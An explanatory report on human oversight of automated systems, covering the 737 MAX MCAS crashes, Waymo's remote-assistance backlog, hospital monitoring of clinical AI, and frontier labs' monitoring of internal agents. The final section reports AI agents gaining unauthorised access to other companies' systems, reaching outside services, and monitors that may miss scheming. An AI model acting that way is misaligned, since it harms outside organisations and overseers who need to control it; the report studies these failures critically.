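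The MAX crashes centred on conventional flight control software, not AI, but the pilots' job was still to oversee an automatic system. They had to notice that it was doing something wrong, work out what, and stop it. Investigators have also documented the case in unusual detail, including what the manufacturer knew beforehand.

### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and, in some conditions, tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, describes MCAS in its September 2019 recommendations, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and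 the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One bad sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in a normal climb.

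In March 2016, a year before the MAX was certified, Boeing increased the maximum stabiliser movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and allowed the system to act at lower speeds. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about the wider speed range. However, an international panel of regulators found that Boeing hadn't updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the change.

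### The response Boeing assumed

An aircraft manufacturer has to rate how dangerous each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The House committee explains that MCAS didn't need a second sensor at that rating.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and correct it with the normal controls. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. FAA guidance presumed that pilots could recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds. The international panel found no studies to support that guidance on reaction times.

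Boeing did test pilots' responses in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it and had pilots assess the danger. But they didn't simulate the sensor failure that could set MCAS off, so these pilots got none of the other warnings that the same failure would cause. The NTSB compared the test with what the two accident crews experienced:

| What the pilots saw, heard or felt | Boeing's simulator test | Both accident flights |
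|---|---|---|
| Nose moving down | Yes | Yes |
| Control column getting heavier | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker (a vibrating column that warns of a stall) | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

Reviewers accepted the assumption that pilots would promptly treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, whatever else was happening in the cockpit, but it failed in operation. A simulator test before certification could probably have exposed the problem if Boeing's engineers had simulated a faulty sensor, with all its consequences, and put ordinary airline pilots at the controls without warning them.

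Boeing already had some evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In November 2012, an engineer emailed colleagues about simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One pilot, with good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

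This turn was a more extreme manoeuvre than airline pilots normally fly, so the result didn't directly contradict the "major" rating. Still, a professional test pilot had needed more than twice the presumed time. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA wrote, reviewed, approved or received these documents, but the House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of the finding only while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

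Boeing also considered whether a faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing the pilot's own corrections, a group of engineers and pilots discussed this possibility and decided they didn't need to redesign the system. Boeing later told the FAA that its staff had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, and that the reasoning was in an email and not in the formal certification records. A reviewer reading the entire certification file would therefore have had no chance to challenge that reasoning.

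### What the manuals left out

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. He argued that the system worked only far outside normal flying conditions, and the FAA agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether he knew about the redesign.

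KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, confirms in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that neither the flight manual nor the training told Lion Air's pilots about MCAS. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed could have pointed to the cause, the report adds, but it wasn't available on the aircraft that crashed.

### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted that aircraft with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told the crew that the aircraft was diving, and the captain cut power to the stabiliser's motor. When he restored power, the problem came back, so he cut it again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

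These pilots saved the aircraft without having heard of MCAS, as Boeing had expected pilots could. But they had help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and they succeeded only after MCAS had activated several times. The captain then reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. He didn't report that the stick shaker had been active or that he had cut power to the electric stabilizer trim, so the next crew had no record of what had worked.

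On Lion Air flight 610 the following morning, the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and alerts about airspeed and altitude followed. The captain asked the first officer to go through the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed while the first officer was asking air traffic control how high they were and requesting somewhere to circle. The pilots had been dealing with what looked like an instrument problem for about two minutes when the flaps fully retracted and MCAS first acted.

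Soon afterwards the pilots extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes. If they had known that MCAS works only with the flaps retracted, they might have left them extended. Instead they retracted the flaps, and over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected. They never identified a runaway stabiliser, according to KNKT, and all 189 people on board died.

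Nine days later, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual, with a description of the effects of a false sensor reading and an instruction for pilots to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and leave it off. This much-improved guidance was in force when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019.

Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor's was about 15. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the pilots discussed the cut-out switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. According to the preliminary findings, adjusting the stabiliser by hand didn't work. Power to the stabiliser appears from the data to have been back on about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two brief corrections, and five seconds later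 MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

This crew had apparently found the right procedure, but too late to regain control. Investigators testing MCAS in a simulator found that the column became too heavy to move after only two activations with no response from the pilot. A crew could therefore lose the chance to intervene while still working out which checklist to use.

### Competing causes, and what the FAA changed

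KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), it concluded that Boeing set events in motion but that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. For example, the mechanic's installation test missed the sensor's error, and the previous captain left the most useful information out of his report.

Accident investigators disagree more openly about the Ethiopian crash. Flightradar24 reports that Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause, and that the American and French agencies, unusually, published separate comments. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, everyone accepts that design and certification mistakes helped create the conditions for the crash, but some of those involved think the pilots' performance played an even greater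 part in what followed. The NTSB's 2019 recommendations don't settle this, because the NTSB left the analysis of the pilots' actions to the accident investigations. The House committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, although much of the evidence against Boeing comes from the company's own emails and test records.

Boeing's assumption was a prediction about what pilots would do, so it was wrong even if the pilots made serious mistakes. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators told victims' families the assumptions were "consistent with current industry guidelines" but "turned out to be incorrect". After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review of MCAS in which they found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. If their draft was right, Boeing could satisfy the rules with a false prediction about pilots.

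Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months. In November 2020, the FAA allowed it to return with new software that compares both sensors and lets MCAS act only once each time the angle becomes too steep. The software also limits MCAS so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training, but most of these changes make the aircraft less dependent on pilots diagnosing a problem quickly.

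The NTSB wanted a broader change because manufacturers were still using the same assessment process for other aircraft. Two of its seven recommendations would require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider how every alert that might accompany a failure would affect the pilots' response. Others called on the FAA to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then make those methods part of certification.

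### How a Waymo asks for help

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When a car encounters something unusual, it can send a question to a remote employee, called a fleet response agent. The agent interprets the scene, but the car still does the driving and doesn't rely solely on the answer. Rallies' *Waymo Confirms No U.S. Remote Driving, Four Assistance Centers With 70 Agents* lists 70 agents at four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, based on figures Waymo supplied to Congress.

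Unlike the radiologist with her worklist, the agents mostly don't have to spot trouble themselves, because the car alerts them when it is uncertain. This avoids the long hours of passive watching that make oversight hard. But it works only if the car requests help when it should and somebody responds soon enough.

A month before the power cut, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors examined training and working practices, watched operations on site for several days, and confirmed that the programme followed an industry consortium's best practice for remote assistance. In the announcement, Waymo did not mention any test of how the programme would handle requests for help from hundreds of cars at once.

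TÜV SÜD also read Waymo's policies and interviewed its staff to audit how the company produces and manages its safety case. It found that the process met an industry guideline and an international standard. Such an audit can show that a company gathers evidence for its claims systematically, but that doesn't mean every claim is true.

Waymo (2024) reported that the same auditor had already approved its programme for working with police and firefighters. That review included tests on a closed course, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes Waymo as saying that the car could recognise an officer's instructions and handle an active accident scene. Passing these tests wouldn't show how long a fire crew would have to wait for someone at Waymo to answer the phone.

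### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. The cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and had its cars pull over.

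More details came out at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond to emergency services and other city staff, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo acknowledged that the surge in requests had slowed both its remote assistance and its hotline for first responders.

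Waymo hasn't said how many requests it received, but a made-up example shows how quickly waiting times can grow. Suppose 70 agents are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 70 a minute. If 20 requests a minute come in, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises this to 100, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and the next car to need help will wait about 13 minutes, even though the agents are working as fast and as well as before.

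Stalled cars can also add to the backlog. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He explained that driverless cars generally stop and request help when their software is uncertain how to proceed. Stopping may well be a safe state for one car on a quiet street, but not for hundreds of cars in traffic lanes during an emergency.

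The power cut caused much of the trouble. Dark signals had already brought traffic to a standstill, and officials were asking residents to stay at home. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile phone networks failed too, so some cars may have had difficulty reaching an agent. Waymo itself attributes the trouble to the surge in requests.

### An assumption that expired

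Waymo in effect assumed that an agent would be free soon after a car asked for confirmation. Its published accounts of the audits don't state this, but the confirmation procedure makes little sense without it. The assumption was probably reasonable at first. Waymo says it set up the procedure early in its service, out of caution, and that it worked during smaller power cuts. Later the company had many more cars and was still expanding. A month before the power cut, California's motor vehicle regulator had allowed it to operate in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, as Waymo noted in a filing with another state agency.

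Waymo could probably have discovered the problem before December without putting any cars on the road. It had records from smaller power cuts, which should show how often a car requests confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights are out and how long an agent takes to answer. It could have estimated the backlog in a city-wide power cut by applying those figures to its current fleet, then checked the estimate with a drill in which simulated cars sent requests to real agents. Predicting how stalled cars would block one another would have been harder, but the backlog estimate alone might have been enough to cause alarm.

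Since the power cut, Waymo has begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing, it also described more training for the hotline's dispatchers and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The change to the cars reduces the need for agents, which should shorten the queue, but it also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. The effect on safety at these junctions depends on how often agents had been preventing mistakes, and Waymo's account doesn't include a figure for this.

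Waymo defends its overall record by saying that it has driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver and made roads safer. That could be true despite the events of December, since its cars might make San Francisco safer on ordinary days, and one bad Saturday would hardly change an average over 100 million miles. But that average doesn't help a fire chief prepare for an earthquake, when many cars could need help at once.

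In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), robotaxi researcher Missy Cummings argued that regulators need rules for how companies use remote assistance. To write them, regulators would need to know how many cars each agent serves. When San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo for that ratio in March, the company declined to disclose it. It also wouldn't say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

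## Can hospitals monitor the AI tools whose documents they receive?

A large share of hospitals don't check whether an AI tool's published accuracy holds for their own patients, though they could monitor many of their tools with records they already keep. They should be good at supervising AI, because they employ trained staff, owe their patients a duty of care, and often find out within days whether a patient had the condition that a tool flagged or missed. The best-known example of this failure to check involves a model for predicting sepsis.

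### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that repeatedly scores patients' risk of sepsis from their records. It became one of the most widely deployed models of its kind.

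The first version was a formula with fixed weights. Researchers who tested it on their own hospitals' patients usually reported its AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. In the best-known evaluation, published in 2021, Wong and colleagues found that the model did substantially worse than Epic had reported. They also found heavy alert fatigue, in which staff get so many needless alerts that they stop paying attention.

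*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* points out that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis tools without first validating them on their own patients. Daily use wouldn't easily have exposed the problem. Nurses see the false alarms, but even a good sepsis model produces many of those. When the model misses a patient, they see no alert, and if a doctor recognises the sepsis anyway, nobody has a reason to look up the score. To count the misses, somebody has to list every patient who had sepsis and check how the model scored each one before treatment began.

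Counting only scores from before treatment began makes a big difference to the result. Many researchers evaluate such models patient by patient, for instance by using each patient's highest score. A patient whose score rose only after a doctor had ordered antibiotics can then count as a success, even though the alert came too late to help.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, using the Epic model as one of its cases. The term means that, even where there is applicable law, responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting a system is not always clearly assigned, or the people responsible don't consistently act on it. The vendor and the hospital could easily each leave local testing of a sepsis model to the other.

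Epic released a second version in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's own data, which should help with differences between hospitals, and it seems much better. Researchers who tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems measured AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But they also found that performance varied a lot between institutions, most alerts were false, and staff still had to deal with a great many of them.

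A model with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alerts because sepsis, like the errors at the benefits agency, is rare. If 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 80% of them and 15% of everyone else, only about one alert in seven would be real. The model's AUC would still be about 0.9, near the top of the measured range.

The same evaluation recommends that hospitals validate the model locally, plan how staff will handle false positives and find ways to silence some alerts. But a nurse who silences a patient's alerts in the morning may miss a real one in the afternoon. Local validation matters more for this version than for the first. If the model learns from each hospital's own data, Epic can't state in advance how accurate it will be at a hospital that hasn't trained it.

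### A label that hospitals are about to lose

American regulators tried to give hospitals better information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software, though hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In late 2023 ONC finalised a transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified software. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes it as the first federal requirement of its kind.

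Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show its users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. The developer must also apply risk management to the tool. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

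Both duties end on 28 December 2026 under HTI-5, a rule that ONC finalised in October. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that it removed only 14. The final rule still removed the source attributes.

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects the entire rule to save $1.55 billion, but many of its changes have nothing to do with AI. ONC adds in the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that developers will have more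 time to work on what hospitals and doctors need from their software.

The first of these reasons is believable, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert would probably have little use for a description of the training data. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a tool's output and act on it within their existing routines, whereas the experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. However, the study covered only 16 people, and the interviews weren't about the American attributes.

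The attributes may still have been useful. A large majority of those who commented on the proposal opposed removing them, and some argued that their real readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, which decide whether to buy a tool and how to check it afterwards. These teams have a baseline if the attributes give the tool's accuracy and describe the patients on whom the vendor measured it. Without a baseline, a hospital that measures 70% sensitivity can't tell whether the tool has deteriorated or was never any better. ONC's observation was about clinicians at the bedside, so it doesn't show how often these teams used the attributes, or whether patients were safer when they did.

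Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so at signing and at every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to employ someone who could work out the tool's accuracy independently.

### What FDA clearance tells a hospital

For AI that counts as a medical device, such as most tools that read scans, a hospital can also look at the FDA's decision. But many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside device review, so the FDA may not have examined a hospital's sepsis alert.

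Clearance often comes with little evidence about patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices, out of 1,357 |
|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 |
| Posted trial results | 12 |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 |
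| Results on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 |

A prospective trial follows patients from when the tool comes into use, so it can find problems that a test on stored images would miss. Some devices surely don't need one. Software that measures the width of a blood vessel, for example, can be useful if the measurement is right. A search for such trials will also miss any that nobody registered or linked to the product. Even so, most hospitals that buy a cleared device can't read beforehand what happened to patients when another hospital used it.

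The gap in the evidence was already known in 2021, when the American Hospital Association's *Study Finds New Commercial AI Devices Often Lack Key Performance Data* described research in *Nature Medicine*. The research found that the clearance process often lacked information needed to judge how a device works in patient care.

Recalls reveal some of the faults found after a device is authorised. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports on a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, which found that 60 of them had been involved in 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so a hospital that buys a newly authorised device has good reason to watch it closely at first. The other 890 devices had no recalls,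 but some may have faults that no hospital has noticed.

### How many hospitals check

About a quarter of American hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). More recent figures are somewhat better. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of these had no continuous way to detect drift, the loss of accuracy that can follow when patients, equipment or working practices change. In the same sample, 47.4% of hospitals didn't evaluate accuracy after deployment.

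A hospital that recalculates its sepsis model's accuracy every week and one that discusses complaints at an annual meeting could both report in a survey that they monitor their AI tools. The 58.1% figure is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the share of hospitals that would notice a fault quickly.

Hospitals differ partly in whether anyone has a defined duty to monitor their AI tools. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes research that sorted academic medical centres into three types. Some have explicit and thorough procedures for evaluating AI. Others are adapting existing procedures for health records or decision support. In the third type, one person decides which models to use, without consistent requirements for evaluating them. This may work well enough if that person is conscientious, but only while they stay in the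 role. The researchers also found that companies that supply health record systems significantly influence how these centres govern AI, and that even well-resourced centres struggle to identify and manage problems.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review, its authors or the journal, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as "formal".

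Even if the count is right, Yesil goes too far in concluding that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". People who write about introducing a tool often submit their paper soon after the launch, and they may leave out monitoring they consider routine, such as a monthly meeting. Twelve studies are also too few to represent hospitals in general, and the national sample suggests that more than half do some monitoring. A more cautious conclusion is that hospitals will find few published examples to copy. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, likewise describe the evidence on particular monitoring methods as sparse and heterogeneous.

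### What good monitoring takes

An NHS hospital trust in England comes fairly close to a good example of this kind of monitoring. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how the trust introduced an AI system for detecting fractures and, during the rollout, studied the cases in which clinicians and the system disagreed. The trust also used a standard improvement method in which staff plan a small change, try it, study the result and adjust.

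The work exposed recurring gaps in safety, staffing, procurement and monitoring, among other areas, and the trust turned them into a checklist to complete before introducing other AI tools. It has since tried the checklist on projects in chest and lung imaging, though its developers don't regard this as independent validation. People from about a dozen fields, including radiology, nursing, clinical safety and data science, helped draft the checklist. Many smaller hospitals don't have all of these specialists, which may be the hardest part of copying the trust's approach.

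The numbers are much more manageable when a hospital compares a tool with its users. At the hospital with the new scanner, a radiologist eventually reads every head scan, whatever its place on the worklist. The hospital can therefore compare her final report with the tool's flag without having any scan read twice. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the tool misses ten of 100 bleeds and raises 45 false alarms in a normal month. The new scanner then takes over a quarter of the scans, and the tool misses 30% of the bleeds on its images.

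| | Bleeds in a month | Misses expected | Misses after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanners | 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| New scanner | 25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| All scanners | 100 | 10 | 15 |

Fifteen misses in a month wouldn't prove much. A tool that was working normally would miss that many by chance about one month in 14, so a manager might reasonably wait for another month's figures. But seven or more misses out of 25 on the new scanner would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The hospital would find the fault much sooner if it sorted the results by scanner, and it would know to do that if someone had read in the vendor's instructions that the tool's accuracy depends on the scanner.

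In a normal month, the comparison would produce about 55 disagreements, which would take a radiologist about nine hours to review at ten minutes each. Somebody would also have to extract the data and keep the program running. The check can't reveal a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed, and automation bias makes such shared mistakes more likely.

Sepsis is harder to monitor in this way. If a correct alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop full sepsis, and the alert will look false in the records. A hospital can avoid this problem at the start by running the tool on current patients and logging its output without showing it to staff, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls silent deployment. The alerts then can't change the outcomes used to judge them. But patients don't benefit from a good tool during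 the test.

Once staff can see the output, the hospital can learn from how they respond by recording what they accept, edit and override. Medicare's trial of AI in deciding whether to approve treatments in advance shows how informative such records can be. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't. They may not have been right every time, but anybody running the system would want to know why they disagreed with it so often. These figures came from public records requests, but a hospital could calculate the same rates from its own logs.

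A hospital that finds a fault must also respond to it, and the Dutch clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors. The analyst who spots seven missed bleeds on the new scanner may not know whom to tell. If the vendor had built in a way to exclude a single scanner, and the hospital had decided beforehand who could do so, staff could put that scanner's images back in order of arrival the same afternoon and keep the tool running for the other scanners.

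## Do frontier laboratories' safety reports show that their monitoring works?

The leading AI laboratories' safety reports show that the laboratories monitor the agents they run internally, and roughly how, but the reports are a poor guide to how much real misbehaviour the monitors miss. Outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models posed little risk of catastrophe in July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, about six weeks after OpenAI staff saw the first warning sign.

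Oversight should be easier for laboratories than for hospitals. A laboratory is the provider, deployer and operator at once, so the people who notice a problem can read the model's logs, change its permissions and shut it down without going through a vendor. But it also runs models that nobody has used before, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the versions it sells. The main worry is misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

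### What the laboratories claim

OpenAI published some measurements of its monitoring in March 2026. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that one of OpenAI's models reviewed the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to staff. OpenAI said it did this across its standard internal deployments. *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reported that about 1,000 conversations raised a moderate alert, many of them during OpenAI's own tests. None raised an alert at the highest level, which covers behaviour such as scheming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that staff had separately reported.

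That last result doesn't show that the monitor catches all misbehavior, because staff can only report what they notice. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, staff notice the ten most obvious cases, and the monitor catches those ten and 30 others. OpenAI could truthfully say that the monitor caught everything its staff caught and more, even though it missed 60 cases.

OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in ordinary use, IT Brief UK reports. Without that rate, the lack of top-level alerts could mean either that no agent was scheming or that the monitor missed it. The monitor also worked only after a session had ended, so it often found an incident too late for staff to prevent it, though it could help them prevent later ones.

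OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that by October had grown to four automated layers, from probes that read a model's internal activity to automated investigations, backed by human responders. OpenAI also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Unlike the list of layers, a detection rate from these tests measures how well the monitors work, but even a high rate applies only to the kinds of attack that OpenAI has already seen or thought to simulate.

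In November, OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it contains models during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

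The claim of a 35-second stop is unusually specific, but somebody has to order the stop first. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If staff spent most of that time working out what was happening and deciding what to do, a 35-second stop would have saved little time.

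Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims, most of which include a level of confidence. Two of the claims concern what would happen if a model were misaligned. Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm would "likely" be averted if it knew about the misalignment, or if the misalignment appeared only in certain contexts. It thinks this is only "somewhat likely" if the model were misaligned in all contexts and nobody had noticed.

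An appendix describes the monitoring, which includes automated reviews of agents' completed work and checks that can block an action before it happens. Anthropic reports evaluations of the automated reviews there and lists important limitations. But "likely" is a judgement, and to reach it from these test results, a reader also has to know what a misaligned model would try to do and whether staff would respond in time. Khuu and colleagues found a similar gap between test results and conclusions in GPT-5's system card.

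Google took part in a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews their developers' risk assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from misaligned agents inside Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI over the four weeks ending on 16 March. Such assessments can go out of date quickly. By October, Rein was citing a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

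### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR whether the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

METR's reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one, but they didn't inspect the monitoring system or its logs. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but didn't change any conclusions.

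A model might not cause a catastrophe for three main reasons: it can't do so without getting caught, it has no tendency to try, or safeguards stop it. Anthropic argues that all three apply. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly for the first reason. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

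METR's agreement with Anthropic is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but that reassurance rests on the models' limited capabilities. It doesn't show whether the monitoring works, which will matter more as models become more capable. By the time the review came out in October, METR had already published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold each one, since an example of a monitor failing could reveal confidential work or a weakness someone could exploit. But if a company tends to withhold such examples, the public version will make its monitoring look better than it is, even if every sentence in that version is true. METR based its own view on a document, so that view isn't a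 measurement of the monitoring either.

Some of Anthropic's public disclosures support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the process failures that Anthropic disclosed in its August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the real internet.

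Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search left out some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among those transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

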